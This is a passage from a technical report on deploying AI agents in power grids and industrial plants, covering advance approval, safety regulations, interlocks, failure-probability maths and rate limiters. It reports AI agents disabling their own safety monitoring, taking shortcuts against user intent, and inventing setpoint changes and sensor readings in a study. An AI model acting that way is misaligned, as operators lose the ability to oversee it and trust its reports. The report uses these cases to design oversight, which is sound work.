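| Resuming after a change to the plant, its sensors or nearby protection settings | The original approvers, after they check that the limits are still safe |
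| Letting the agent change its own limits | Nobody |

The approvers should include someone who is not responsible for the plant's output, for the same reason that NERC gives the review to a coordinator. If an operator needs to make a larger change than the limit allows in an emergency, they can make it by hand, so that a wider limit doesn't stay in place afterward.

An agent's authority should also end on a fixed date. A remedial action scheme has fixed logic and can stay in service for decades if it passes its reviews, but an agent's supplier may release several new versions a year. One year is a sensible starting point for a plant affected by the weather, because it gives approvers a full set of seasons to examine. The control system should warn staff well before the date and hand over to the fallback controller while the plant is steady, because an approval that expired during a disturbance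 would create another hazard.

The authority should end early after events such as an action outside the limits, a failure to act when expected, or a plant condition outside the tested range. A near miss should also end it, even if the interlocks worked.

### Guidance from the cybersecurity agencies

In December 2025, nine government agencies from seven countries, including the US cybersecurity agency CISA, published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. It advises owners of operational technology, the computers and devices that control physical equipment, to limit active control by AI without a person in the loop, for reasons of safety and latency.

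The latency is probably the AI system's own delay, since the agencies warn earlier that AI may be too slow for the strict timing of industrial control. Human review would add to that delay, so latency is a stronger reason to keep a slow agent out of a fast control loop than to have a person approve its actions there. The agencies also recognise that problems can escalate before operators notice them. For AI that changes control logic, they suggest using safety thresholds, other sensors or changes of state to create points where a person can intervene.

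Advance approval is compatible with this voluntary guidance, because the agencies ask owners to limit unsupervised control rather than end it. The limits must actually constrain the AI, and the plant needs a way to return to ordinary automation or manual control when the AI performs badly. The agencies also recommend considering established technology first. For example, a simple relay could arrest a fall in frequency while the agent plans how much reserve to hold. Advance approval is harder to justify for language models, which CISA and its partners write "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings.

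In May 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate published stricter guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, written with agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It recommends that agents take no high-impact action without prior human approval, and that designers or operators, never the agent, decide when approval is necessary. It also recommends classifying actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, which is close to the second sorting test.

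"Prior human approval" could in theory include approval given months earlier. But the May guidance also recommends review or approval checkpoints for actions where an error would be costly, such as resetting a system or deleting critical records. This most naturally means that a person approves each such action when it comes up. Advance approval therefore satisfies the guidance for small, reversible moves but probably not for high-impact ones. On that reading, an agent that controlled 1,000 MW of batteries would not meet the guidance. It would also go against the agencies' broader advice to use agents only for low-risk tasks.

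The May guidance, however, deals mainly with agents built on language models in IT environments, and refers readers to the December document for operational technology. Its approval requirement makes sense for deleting a database, because the deletion can wait ten minutes. If an operator applied the same rule to frequency response, the approval would arrive after the relays had disconnected customers. In a plant where events move that fast, the better way to follow the rule is to leave high-impact actions to fixed, tested logic rather than to the agent.

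### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight only for AI systems it classes as high-risk. One high-risk category covers safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity, so it may include a grid agent. The category doesn't list chemical plants or hospital ventilation, but an agent used there could still be high-risk as a safety component of a regulated product.

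The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (July 2026) amended the definition of a safety component. A system used solely for non-safety aspects of performance optimisation, efficiency or automation no longer counts as one. But a system whose failure would endanger health and safety counts even if its supplier sells it as an optimiser. An owner therefore has to consider both what an agent is for and what it could do if it malfunctioned.

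The European Commission's draft guidelines interpret the high-risk infrastructure category narrowly. According to *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a briefing by the Irish law firm McCann FitzGerald, a system falls within the category only if it directly protects the infrastructure from physical harm and its user is an organisation that the authorities have designated as a critical entity. The same agent could therefore fall within the category at one company but not at another.

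Some examples on the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page are hard to reconcile. A system that detects anomalies in grid data to support decisions about critical functions such as grid stability is high-risk, but one that warns the control room of impending outages is not, partly because it does not act by itself. In the traffic examples, a system that adjusts the lights is high-risk and one that only analyses traffic flow is not. By analogy, an agent that moves grid equipment is more likely to be high-risk than one that gives advice.

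The solar fleet that cuts its output when prices turn negative is a difficult case, because its scheduling agent has a commercial purpose but can disturb the grid's voltage. The draft guidelines exclude a forecasting system whose errors could affect grid stability, because its link to the harm is indirect. The amended definition could still cover an agent that directly controls the plants. A company cannot avoid the duty by adding a reviewer, since Cuatrecasas, a Spanish law firm, reports that human involvement does not take a system out of the high-risk class.

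If the agent is high-risk, Article 14 of the Act requires that people be able to oversee it effectively while it is in use. The strength of oversight must match the system's risks and autonomy, according to the text reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu. Under the European Commission's *Article 14* text, the people in charge must be able to disregard, override or reverse the system's output, and to stop the system in a way that leaves it in a safe state. They must also remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

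Article 14 of the EU AI Act does not require a person to approve each action an agent takes. It has such a rule only for remote biometric identification, where two people must confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Lawmakers could have written a similar rule for power grids but did not. Advance approval within limits therefore appears to satisfy Article 14, provided that operators can withdraw the agent at any time and reverse what it has done.

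An agent that takes fast, irreversible actions would have trouble meeting a requirement for human oversight, because a person could neither override nor reverse them. So would a stop button that only freezes the equipment in its last position. If the agent has just closed a cooling valve, freezing the valve leaves the reactor without cooling, so the button has to transfer control to something that can keep the plant safe.

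These duties do not yet apply. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) gives the amended dates as 2 December 2027 for the standalone high-risk categories, which include critical infrastructure, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The original date for critical infrastructure was 2 August 2026. The delay gives the EU time to publish technical standards, and a company that follows them will be presumed to comply with the Act.

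According to McCann FitzGerald, an agent already in use before December 2027 is exempt from the duty unless its design changes significantly, although public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. An owner who plans to retrain an agent after the December 2027 deadline should find out beforehand whether the change would end the exemption. The exemption also makes the Act a poor guide to whether an existing agent is safe.

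### Situations nobody foresaw

Advance approval is limited because people can only approve what they have thought of. If something else happens, the agent still has its permission and may act on it many times before anyone checks. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a related security problem, in which a system checks permissions only at start-up and an attacker later exploits the outdated approval. An agent can also cause problems while staying within its limits. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) warned again in August that agents may find shortcuts that technically achieve a goal but conflict with what the user intended.

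The best approach is to approve a tested range of conditions and have the agent's permission end automatically outside it. Separate software compares current measurements with that range before every action. For example, a reactor's agent might have authority to act between 395 and 402 K and lose it at 403 K, whatever the cause. The approvers then only have to decide how far from normal the agent may continue to act, without predicting why the reactor might overheat.

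The May guidance similarly recommends that agents stop and refer uncertain situations to a person. That rule needs two changes in a plant where events move too fast for human review. Something other than the agent should judge whether a situation is uncertain, since a model can be confident and wrong. And when the agent stops, control must pass immediately to the fallback controller, because the person may not arrive in time.

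Case-by-case approval would not solve the problem on such a plant either. Like the people who approved actions in advance, the reviewer did not foresee the situation, but has seconds or minutes to understand it instead of months. Bridges gives operators no credit for responding to a fault that is new to them.

The reply is weaker when the measurements don't show the danger. In Spain, a check on the 400 kV voltage at the Granada transformer would have left an agent authorized to act until the transformer tripped. At T2 Laboratories, a range based on earlier batches would have stopped an agent before the second reaction began, but it would not have restored the cooling. For dangers like these, the plant depends on equipment that works even if nobody understands the cause, such as a relief disk set to burst at a low enough pressure.

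## Building interlocks that the agent cannot change

When events in a plant move too fast for human review, the main protection is often interlocks, which act on a measurement regardless of what the AI agent has commanded. But they must act in time, and the agent must have no way to alter them.

### From sensor to valve

A safety instrumented system carries out one or more safety instrumented functions, each protecting the plant from a particular hazard. A sensor measures the process, a logic solver (a dedicated controller or relay) compares the reading with a limit, and a final element, such as a valve or circuit breaker, acts. In *Safety Life Cycle per IEC / ISA 61511*, Honeywell safety engineer Goteti (2020) describes a pressure vessel with several layers of protection.

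| Pressure | What happens |
|---|---|
| 3 bar | Normal operation |
| 3.5 bar | An alarm sounds |
| 3.75 bar | The safety function closes a shut-off valve |
| 4 bar | A relief valve opens |
| 5 bar | The vessel reaches the highest pressure its design allows |

The shut-off valve needs power to stay open, so a power cut or a broken wire closes it.

Suppose the ordinary control valve sticks open and the pressure rises by 0.02 bar per second (this rate and the response times are invented). The vessel would reach 5 bar after 100 seconds, which is the process safety time. It reaches the 3.75 bar limit after 37.5 seconds. The interlock's sensor then takes 1 second, its logic 0.5 seconds and its valve 10 seconds, so the flow stops after 49 seconds, just before the relief valve would open.

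If an agent has changed the operating conditions so that the same fault raises the pressure by 0.1 bar per second, the process safety time is only 20 seconds, but the response still takes 11.5 seconds. The shut-off valve closes after 19 seconds, when the pressure would be 4.9 bar if the relief valve had not opened. Above about 0.11 bar per second, the shut-off valve closes too late. Whoever approves the agent's limits therefore needs to check that every nearby safety function can respond in time to the fastest pressure rise those limits allow.

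### Permissives and trips

The shut-off valve in this example is part of a trip, an interlock that forces an action when a measurement crosses a limit. A permissive is an interlock that blocks an action until certain conditions hold. For example, it might keep a feed pump from starting until the reactor's stirrer is turning and its cooling water is flowing.

A permissive stops a command before the equipment moves, so it uses none of the process safety time. It is also useful against actions that look harmless. At Seveso, a permissive might have kept the stirrer running until the jacket had cooled, and it would work the same way on an agent that tried to pause a batch.

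But a permissive can't help when an agent does too little. If the agent fails to open a cooling valve, there is no command to block, so the plant needs a trip to open it. Many permissives also check the conditions only at the start, so the feed pump would keep running if the stirrer stopped later.

Designers can use a permissive and a trip on the same equipment. The hypothetical isolation room normally sits 10 Pa below the corridor and must stay at least 2.5 Pa below it. A permissive could block commands to slow the exhaust fan whenever the pressure difference is under 6 Pa. If the difference still fell to 4 Pa, a trip could return both fans to fixed speeds.

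### Voting among sensors

A sensor can miss a real danger, or it can report a false one and shut the plant down unnecessarily. Extra sensors help, but the benefit depends on how many must agree before the logic acts. The table assumes that each sensor has a 1% chance of either error and that the sensors fail independently.

| Sensors that must agree | Chance of missing a danger | Chance of a false trip |
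|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 1 of 2 | 0.01% | 2% |
| 2 of 2 | 2% | 0.01% |
| 2 of 3 | 0.03% | 0.03% |

Requiring two of three to agree is a good compromise, because one faulty sensor can neither cause a trip nor prevent one.

The calculation no longer holds if the sensors share a weakness. If a technician calibrates all three against the same faulty gauge, all three will be wrong. If just 5% of each sensor's failures have a shared cause, the chance that two of three miss a danger rises from 0.03% to about 0.08%. Using different types of sensor, such as a pressure transmitter and a pressure switch, makes shared failures less likely.

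### How often a trip fails

The probability of failure on demand is the chance that a safety function does not work when the process needs it. A valve that has stood open for months may have seized without anyone knowing. If hidden failures like this occur λ times a year and staff test the valve every T years, the chance that it has failed rises from zero just after a test to about λT just before the next one. On average,

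probability of failure on demand = λ · T / 2

Goteti applies this to a valve with one hidden failure in ten years, a sensor with one in 100 years and a logic solver with one in 1,000 years. If staff test all three once a year, the total is 0.05 + 0.005 + 0.0005 = 0.0555, and the valve accounts for 90% of it.

The international standards group these probabilities into safety integrity levels, or SILs.

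| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Factor by which it reduces risk |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.1 to 0.01 | 10 to 100 |
| SIL 2 | 0.01 to 0.001 | 100 to 1,000 |
| SIL 3 | 0.001 to 0.0001 | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| SIL 4 | Below 0.0001 | Over 10,000 |

The vessel needs SIL 2, so 0.0555 is too high. Testing everything monthly would reduce the figure to 0.0046, or the plant could keep yearly tests and fit two valves, either of which can stop the flow. Goteti gets 0.008 for this arrangement by multiplying the two valves' average probabilities of failure. Both valves are most likely to have failed late in the year, so the true figure is nearer 0.009, which is still within SIL 2. A single valve with a tenth of the failure rate gives 0.0105, which just misses SIL 2.

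These calculations cover only random hardware failures. Goteti notes that no mathematical model exists for systematic failures, such as software bugs and wrong specifications. Most failures in a learned model are systematic, so nobody can calculate a comparable probability for an AI agent. This is a good reason to keep the agent out of the safety function and use simpler equipment instead.

### How an agent uses up the protection

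Each time the process reaches a trip's limit, it places a demand on the trip. The number of harmful events depends on both the trip and the number of demands:

harmful events a year = demands a year × probability of failure on demand

If a control fault occurs once in ten years and the trip fails once in 100 demands, a harmful event occurs 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 times a year, or once in 1,000 years. On Goteti's vessel, the relief valve also fails once in 100 demands, which reduces the frequency to once in 100,000 years. That is the target in this example for an accident that could kill one person.

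Now suppose an agent runs the vessel and the pressure reaches the trip limit once a year. The trip is as reliable as before, but it now lets through 1 × 0.01 = 0.01 harmful events a year. Even with the relief valve, the accident rate is ten times the target. An agent has an incentive to let the pressure reach the limit this often if the plant is most profitable when run close to its limits.

The trip's record is unlikely to reveal the problem, because after ten years and ten demands there is still a 90% chance that it has worked every time. Counting demands is more informative but slow, because at an average of one a year, 37% of years will have none. Staff can find out sooner by counting how often the pressure passes the 3.5 bar alarm and comparing the count with those from years before the agent was installed.

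### When demands become frequent

The simple multiplication stops being accurate above about one demand a year. With a yearly test and few demands, staff will probably find and repair a broken trip at the test before it is needed. With frequent demands, the process reaches the limit before the test, and an accident exposes the fault. Staff then repair the trip, so accidents cannot outnumber the trip's hidden failures, however many demands there are.

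If demands arrive at random, D times a year, a better formula is

harmful events a year = λ · (1 − (1 − e^(−D·T)) / (D·T))

A trip with a 0.01 probability of failure and yearly tests has λ = 0.02, or one hidden failure in 50 years.

| Demands a year | Simple multiplication | Better formula |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.007 |
| 12 | 0.12 | 0.018 |
| 52 | 0.52 | 0.020 |

The ceiling of 0.02 harmful events a year is still 20 times the original figure. More testing also helps much less when demands are frequent. Monthly tests cut the number of harmful events to a twelfth at 0.1 demands a year, but only from 0.020 to 0.015 a year at 52 demands a year.

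For this reason, the standards use the probability of failure on demand only up to one demand a year. Above that, they use the rate of dangerous failures per hour. A rate of 0.02 dangerous failures a year is about 2.3 per million hours, which puts the trip in SIL 1, although it was on the border of SIL 2 when demands were rare.

The ceiling also lets the designer protect against an agent whose behaviour is hard to predict. If the trip's hidden failures are no more frequent than the tolerable rate of harmful events, the plant stays within that rate however often the agent pushes it to the limit. To keep harmful events at the original 0.001 a year, the vessel's trip could have only one hidden failure in 1,000 years instead of one in 50. Such a trip would be expensive, and frequent use could wear out the valve and raise its failure rate, so it may be cheaper to keep the agent away from the limit.

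### Separate sensors and no write access

The risk calculation multiplies probabilities, which is valid only if the failures are independent. Suppose the agent and the trip share a pressure sensor that sticks at a low reading once in 100 years. The agent responds by raising the pressure, and the false reading also prevents the trip from acting, which causes 0.01 harmful events a year before counting the relief valve. If the trip has its own sensor, the agent still raises the pressure when its sensor sticks, but the trip fails in only 1 in 100 of those cases, which reduces harmful events to 0.0001 a year.

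The same reasoning applies to valves. A trip needs a separate shut-off valve because it cannot stop the flow by closing a control valve that has stuck open.

An agent may need to know whether a trip has operated, but it never needs to write to the safety system. CISA and its partner agencies recommend sending data out of the control network to an AI system without giving that system standing access back in. For safety systems, the FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022) recommends a unidirectional gateway, a device that lets data out but nothing in. It also advises plants to put safety systems on isolated networks and never to connect the workstations that program them to any other network. The rule about workstations should also apply to agents that help engineers write control logic, because an agent with access to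 a workstation could otherwise reach the safety system through it.

### The Triton attack

In 2017, attackers moved through the business and control networks of a petrochemical plant in the Middle East until they reached its safety system. They installed malware called Triton on the plant's Schneider Electric Triconex safety controllers. The US government attributes the malware to a Russian state research institute.

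The FBI reports that the Triton malware altered the controllers' software in memory and gave the attackers complete remote control. The attackers could have stopped the safety system from acting in an emergency. But bugs in the malware caused an anomaly that several controllers detected, and the plant shut down safely. The investigation of the shutdown uncovered the attack. Better-written malware might have stayed hidden until the safety system was needed.

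The controllers that the Triton malware targeted had a physical key switch, and the malware could work only with the key in the "PROGRAM" position, according to a US government advisory that the vulnerability database GCVE reproduces. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security advised plants to show an alarm whenever the switch is in that position, and to remove the key and store it securely.

An AI agent with broad network access could reach a safety system by a similar route without hostile intent. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had weakened their own safety monitoring while carrying out tasks, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). A physical key can stop software from changing the controller's logic, whatever the reason for the attempt.

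### Bypasses and resets

Maintenance staff sometimes have to bypass a trip, for example to test a sensor without shutting down the plant. Even an authorised bypass reduces protection. A trip bypassed for eight hours a month is out of service for 96 hours a year, or 1.1% of the time. If its target is no more than one failure in 100 demands, the bypasses alone would use up the whole allowance.

A bypass should require a physical switch that the agent cannot operate, show an alarm while it is active, and end after a set time. The agent should also lose permission for any action that relies on the bypassed trip. For example, if a reactor's high-temperature trip is bypassed, the agent should not be allowed to raise the temperature setpoint.

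Resets need similar control. If an agent can restart the plant after each trip, it can repeat the same mistake until the trip fails. A person should find out why the trip operated before anyone resets it.

A faulty sensor can act as an accidental bypass, so the designer has to decide what happens when one fails. In Goteti's example, a failed pressure sensor starts a repair timer, and the shut-off valve closes if the timer runs out. The time allowed for repair should depend on how often the interlock has to act. A repair time that is reasonable when the interlock acts once in ten years may be too long if an agent now causes it to act several times a year.

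### What safety standards say about AI

Mature functional-safety standards do not yet cover AI, and some forbid it, according to TR 5469, a technical report from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC (2024). The report, which offers guidance rather than requirements, classifies uses of AI by how they connect to a safety function.

| Usage level | How the plant uses AI |
|---|---|
| A | Inside the safety system, to make decisions or for tasks such as diagnostics |
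| B | Only as a tool for developing the safety system |
| C | Outside the safety function, but with a possible indirect effect on it |
| D | Outside the safety function, with enough separation and control to have no effect on it |

A second scale classifies the technology. Engineers can develop Class I technology under existing safety standards, while Class II needs additional methods. For Class III, no known method yet reduces the risk enough. Deep-learning models usually belong to Class II or III. At levels A to C, the guidance covers only models that finish learning before they enter service. At level D, existing standards are sufficient, even for a model that continues to learn.

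ISO/IEC gives AI that changes the demand rate on a safety system as an example of level C. An agent that raises the rate from one demand in ten years to one a year therefore belongs at level C, even behind a one-way link. If a supplier claims level D because the agent has no write access to the safety system, the owner should also have to show that fixed limits keep the agent from raising the demand rate, or that the trip is reliable enough for frequent demands.

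Putting a learned model inside the safety function is much harder to justify. IEC 61508 has stricter rules for components whose failure modes engineers do not fully understand. Under one of its methods, such a component can be used without redundancy only if at least 60% of its failures are safe or detectable by diagnostics. It is hard to see how anyone could establish that percentage for a large neural network.

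ISO/IEC also sees problems with relying on a human supervisor. Its example is a driver who takes over from an automated car because it seems too cautious, not knowing there is black ice on the road. An operator who overrides a safety function could make the same mistake, so manual control of the agent should not include control of the safety trips.

DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body, describes the first part of TS 22440, a planned technical specification with more specific rules. It will set requirements for AI inside safety functions, conventional safety functions that protect a system using AI, and AI tools that help design or verify safety functions. According to ISO/IEC, the comment period for a committee draft of Part 3, which gives examples, closed on 11 April 2026. Until the specification is final, a plant that installs an agent can use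 TR 5469 to organise its safety case but cannot claim compliance with TS 22440.

### False trips and shared thresholds

A trip can also cause harm if it happens when it shouldn't, or when the rest of the system needs the equipment to stay on. When Great Britain's grid frequency fell in August 2019, an oil refinery's own protection shut it down safely, but the refinery took several weeks to resume full operation, according to *GB power system disruption on 9 August 2019* (Energy Emergencies Executive Committee, 2020). False trips can tempt staff to bypass the protection. At Little Barford power station, where conflicting speed readings had tripped a turbine, the owner later adjusted the sensitivity of the measurements rather than bypassing the protection.

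The damage can be much greater when many devices share one threshold. In 2005 and 2006, Germany introduced a rule requiring generators on the low-voltage network to switch off immediately if the frequency rose to 50.2 Hz. A high frequency means the grid has too much power, so the rule made sense when solar panels supplied very little of it. By 2012, according to the energy consultant Döring, Germany had about 31 GW of solar capacity, around 70% of it on the low-voltage network.

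A small surplus could then have become a severe shortage, even though each inverter, the device that connects solar panels to the grid, had followed its safety rule correctly. BMWi's *Grid-related ancillary services*, a page from the German economy ministry, compares the solar capacity at risk to 9 to 13 large power stations. The European grid's reserves could cover a loss of only about 3 GW.

Spreading out the thresholds solves much of the problem. Suppose the grid has a 1 GW surplus and 12 GW of solar panels all switch off at 50.2 Hz. The grid is then 11 GW short. If the panels instead have 12 different thresholds, with 1 GW at each, the first group to switch off removes the surplus and the others stay connected.

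In July 2012, Germany ordered a retrofit of existing installations within three years. The municipal utility Stadtwerke Flensburg's *technische Vorgaben für die SystemStabilitätsVerordnung (SysStabV)* (2012) explains that the modified plants would switch off at different frequencies. FNN's *Study on the 50.2Hz problem* (2011) had estimated the cost for solar systems at €65 million to €175 million. pv magazine's *Germany retrofits 200000 PV installations to meet 50 Hz requirement* (2014) reports that the work involved hundreds of thousands of installations and was delayed, partly because grid operators, owners, installers and manufacturers all had to take part. A grid expert quoted in a more recent Clean Energy Wire article says that inverters now reduce their output continuously instead of switching off. This avoids a sudden loss of output at any one frequency.

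Great Britain's grid automatically disconnects customers in stages as its frequency falls. In England and Wales, the first stage disconnects 5% of demand at 48.8 Hz and the second another 5% at 48.75 Hz. All nine stages together should disconnect 60% by 47.8 Hz. In 2019, only the first stage operated, so most customers kept their power.

The gaps between stages need as much care as the thresholds. Several stages may operate before the first has had time to work if the gaps are too small, and the later stages may come too late if they are too large. The Energy Emergencies Executive Committee explains that the lowest stage in Great Britain used to be at 47.0 Hz, and that an expert panel's concern about slow disconnection led to the present range in 2007. The settings also need checking on site. In 2019, one company in Scotland mistakenly disconnected 22 MW at 48.8 Hz because its equipment had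 the wrong setting.

Copies of an AI agent could recreate Germany's problem. Suppose a supplier installs the same agent on 500 batteries of 10 MW each, and each battery has a local interlock that disconnects it at the same frequency. Each owner has approved the loss of 10 MW, but the grid could lose 5 GW at once, more than the 3 GW of reserves in the German example. The supplier should add up the capacity that shares each threshold and give the total to the grid operator, because no owner knows how many other sites use the same setting. The supplier should repeat this check before installing any software update that changes the threshold at every site.

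## Limiting how far and how fast the agent can move a setting

An interlock acts only after a measurement has crossed its limit. Designers can also restrict the AI agent's ordinary changes, so that a person has time to notice and reverse a wrong one before it becomes dangerous. They can use four kinds of limit, shown here for a temperature setpoint.

| Limit | Example |
|---|---|
| Hard limit | The setpoint must stay between 15 and 21 °C |
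| Rate limiter | The setpoint may change by at most 0.4 °C a minute |
| Minimum interval | The agent must wait at least ten minutes between changes |
| Cumulative change budget | The setpoint may end up no more than 3 °C from its approved value until a person allows more |

### Where to enforce the limits

In *Narrow and Deep*, Joo and Kim (2026) let language-model agents run a real plant that supplies very dry air to a test chamber. The agents could change settings only through a separate program, which checked each command against a list of permitted settings, an allowed range of values, and limits on step size, hourly change, cumulative change and waiting time. It also checked whether a person had recently changed something, so an agent would not undo an operator's work. If a command passed, the program wrote the new value, read it back and logged it.

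In 14 live runs, the agents sent 61 commands and the program refused 25. Fifteen of those were for settings the agents weren't allowed to change, nine would have exceeded the cumulative limit, and one was too large a step. Joo and Kim had not told the agents what the limits were, so agents that knew them might have exceeded them less often. The agents still brought the plant into the target range in 12 of the runs.

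In at least four runs, agents reported setpoint changes that they had not made. One agent sent no commands for more than three hours but reported five changes in that time, and it invented readings to confirm four of them. A supervisor should therefore follow the program's log rather than the agent's reports.

A limit that exists only in the agent's instructions works only if the agent follows it. *Agent-authored deposition recipes for X-ray multilayer mirrors* (2026) describes a language-model agent running a machine that coats mirrors with thin layers. The machine's control software restricts what the agent can do, but the limits on how fast the agent may raise the power are project policy that no interlock enforces.

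It is better to enforce limits in a separate program than to rely on the agent to enforce them, provided the agent has no other way to reach the equipment. A limit in the plant's own controller applies to every program that sends it commands. The equipment can also impose a limit. For example, if a valve's motor takes a minute to open it, no software can open it faster. The limits that safety depends on should be in the controller or the equipment.

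### How to choose the maximum rate

Suppose a wrong command makes a tank's temperature rise at a steady rate. The reviewer needs some time to get a decision to the equipment, and the plant then needs more time to undo the change. In the worst case, the temperature keeps rising at the same rate throughout, so the total rise is the rate multiplied by both times added together. That rise must fit within the margin to the safety limit:

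maximum rate = margin to the safety limit ÷ (review time + time to undo)

With 6 K of margin, 10 minutes to review and 5 minutes to undo, the maximum rate is 6 ÷ 15 = 0.4 K per minute. At that rate, the tank is 4 K warmer when the reviewer's decision takes effect, which leaves 2 K for heat that is still arriving. At 1 K per minute, the tank would reach its limit after six minutes, before the ten-minute review was finished.

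The calculation assumes that the review starts as soon as the temperature begins to move. If staff only find out from an alarm at 2 K above normal, 4 K of margin remains and the maximum rate falls to 0.27 K per minute. If they have no alarm and check the trend every half hour, the designer must add 30 minutes to the time, which lowers the maximum rate to 0.13 K per minute.

The limit needs a further correction if the agent moves the setting in steps. An agent that acts every five minutes can make four changes in 15 minutes, counting one at the start and one at the end. To keep the total within 6 K, each step can be at most 1.5 K. Steps of 2 K also average 0.4 K per minute, but four of them add up to 8 K.

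The rule limits how fast the dangerous quantity changes, which may differ from how fast the setting changes. In the earlier example of batteries wrongly discharging into Great Britain's grid, the frequency keeps rising even after their output stops changing, so the rule caps their power rather than how fast it changes. With 0.5 Hz of margin and an automatic check that needs ten seconds to detect and reverse the error, the cap would be about 440 MW.

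A rate limiter may give no protection if the plant can run away. The hypothetical reactor from the earlier sections would overheat if its coolant were just 1 K warmer than normal, however slowly the agent had warmed it, so the coolant temperature needs a hard limit.

### Fast towards safety, slow away from it

The limiter also does not stop disturbances that the agent did not cause. If a cooling pump fails and the tank warms by 1 K per minute, its 6 K margin is gone in six minutes regardless of the limit on the agent.

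The limiter can make this failure worse. Suppose the agent correctly tries to lower the setpoint by 6 K to bring in more cooling. At 0.4 K per minute, the change takes 15 minutes, but the tank reaches its safety limit after 6 minutes.

For this reason, designers often make limits asymmetric. The agent might be allowed to raise the setpoint by only 0.4 K per minute but lower it as fast as the equipment safely can. An unnecessary drop then reduces production while the setpoint recovers, which takes 15 minutes after a drop of 6 K. If the agent's commands fluctuate, the setpoint tends to stay near the lowest value commanded, because it follows each drop immediately and each rise slowly.

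The safe direction to move a setting depends on where it is used. Speeding up the exhaust fan in an infectious patient's room helps keep germs inside, but in an operating theatre it could draw in air from the corridor. Some settings are dangerous to move too far in either direction. If an agent cools a reactor too much while feed is still entering, unreacted material can build up and later react all at once. These settings need limits in both directions, or limits that change with the plant's state.

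### How a rate limiter can cause oscillation

A rate limiter on a setpoint leaves the PID controller free to move the valve at full speed. Putting the limiter between the controller and the valve is riskier, because it delays the controller's corrections:

1. The tank gets too warm, and the controller commands the cooling valve to open quickly.
2. The limiter slows the valve, so the tank gets warmer still and the controller commands a wider opening.
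3. The tank cools to its target. The controller now commands less cooling, but the valve is too far open and can close only slowly.
4. The tank gets too cold. If it is now further from the target than it was at the start, the next command is larger, the valve falls further behind, and the swings grow.

The delay depends on the size of the swing. Suppose the controller's command goes up and down once a minute, and the limiter lets the valve move by 0.5 percentage points per second. The valve can travel only 15 points in each half-minute, or 7.5 points either side of the middle. For commands larger than about ±9 points, the delay as an angle, with a full cycle as 360°, is

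delay = arccos(7.5 ÷ size of the commanded swing)

| Commanded swing | Actual swing | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| ±4 points | ±4 points | None |
| ±10 points | ±7.5 points | 41°, or 7 seconds |
| ±20 points | ±7.5 points | 68°, or 11 seconds |
| ±40 points | ±7.5 points | 79°, or 13 seconds |

Engineers call the extra delay a loop can tolerate its phase margin. A loop with a margin of 45° would pass any test that used small movements, but the delay the limiter adds to a ±20-point command would exceed that margin. The limiter also shrinks the valve's movement, which steadies some loops, but in a plant that is unstable without constant correction, the weaker response is a second danger.

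The clearest evidence of this problem comes from aircraft. The National Research Council's *Aviation Safety and Pilot Control* (1997) found that control surfaces were moving at their maximum rate in most of the severe pilot-involved oscillations that had flight recordings. In the dangerous "cliff-like" cases, an aircraft could fly very well until the oscillation suddenly began.

### The Gripen crashes

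On 8 August 1993, a JAS 39 Gripen fighter crashed during a flying display in central Stockholm. The rate limit was physical, because the aircraft's control surfaces could only turn so fast. According to the Swedish accident investigators' report, SHK's *Rapport ML 1993:3* (1993), the pilot was rolling out of a slow turn and briefly pushed the stick fully to the right. The control surfaces reached their maximum speed, and the aircraft's response fell further and further behind the stick.

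The pilot's corrections took effect too late, and the aircraft began to swing in roll and pitch. Within about 2.5 seconds, the pitching had grown too large to control and the aircraft stalled. The pilot ejected unhurt, and about 15 people reported injuries, most fairly minor. The cockpit warning came on only after the aircraft was out of control.

The Gripen was unstable by design, so its computers had to keep moving the same surfaces the pilot used to steer. SHK concluded that the flight control system had let the pilot give commands faster than the surfaces could follow. Flaws in the control system had also caused an earlier Gripen crash in February 1989. The developers knew that the aircraft could stall but judged the margin sufficient because they did not expect a pilot to fly in a way that would cause it. SHK considered that judgement reasonable but thought the known risks of rate limits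 should have prompted a deeper analysis. Designers should be equally wary of assuming that an AI agent will not normally command large, rapid changes.

Saab's engineers later described part of the remedy in *Rate limiters with phase compensation in JAS 39 Gripen* (Rundqwist, Stahl-Gunnarsson and Enhagen, 1997). Software rate limiters keep the hydraulics from reaching their own limit. A software limiter causes the same kind of delay as the hydraulic limit, so the engineers combined it with phase compensation, which makes the limited signal reverse sooner after the command reverses. Hanke (1998), at the German Aerospace Center, also identified the added delay as the main cause of these instabilities and proposed a filter to reduce it in *Phase compensation*.

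Industrial plants can often use simpler remedies. *Practical Active Disturbance Rejection Control* (2019) recommends feeding the signal back to the controller after the limits have been applied, so that it works from the command the valve actually received. Engineers can also make the controller respond less strongly or smooth its target, though this slows the response somewhat. *Simple yet Effective Anti-windup Techniques for Amplitude and Rate Saturation* (2026) notes that NASA had reported the problem on an F-104A aircraft by 1961, but that simple methods for handling rate limits have received little attention since.

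Even a limiter on the setpoint can cause oscillation if the agent changes the setpoint in response to measurements, because the agent then forms a second, slower feedback loop. A minimum interval between changes helps by giving the plant time to respond. In Joo and Kim's plant, the chamber temperature had a time constant of about three hours, so only about 5% of a change's eventual effect would appear in the first ten minutes. An agent that judged the change too small at that point and made another would probably overshoot.

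### Checking a new controller before it runs

An agent that tunes a controller can cause rapid movements without sending any commands to the equipment. *An LLM-Assisted Multi-Agent Control Framework for Roll-to-Roll Manufacturing Systems* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a check for this on roll-to-roll machines, which pull a long sheet of material, such as film for flexible electronics, through a series of motor-driven rollers. If the tension changes too much, the sheet can wrinkle or tear.

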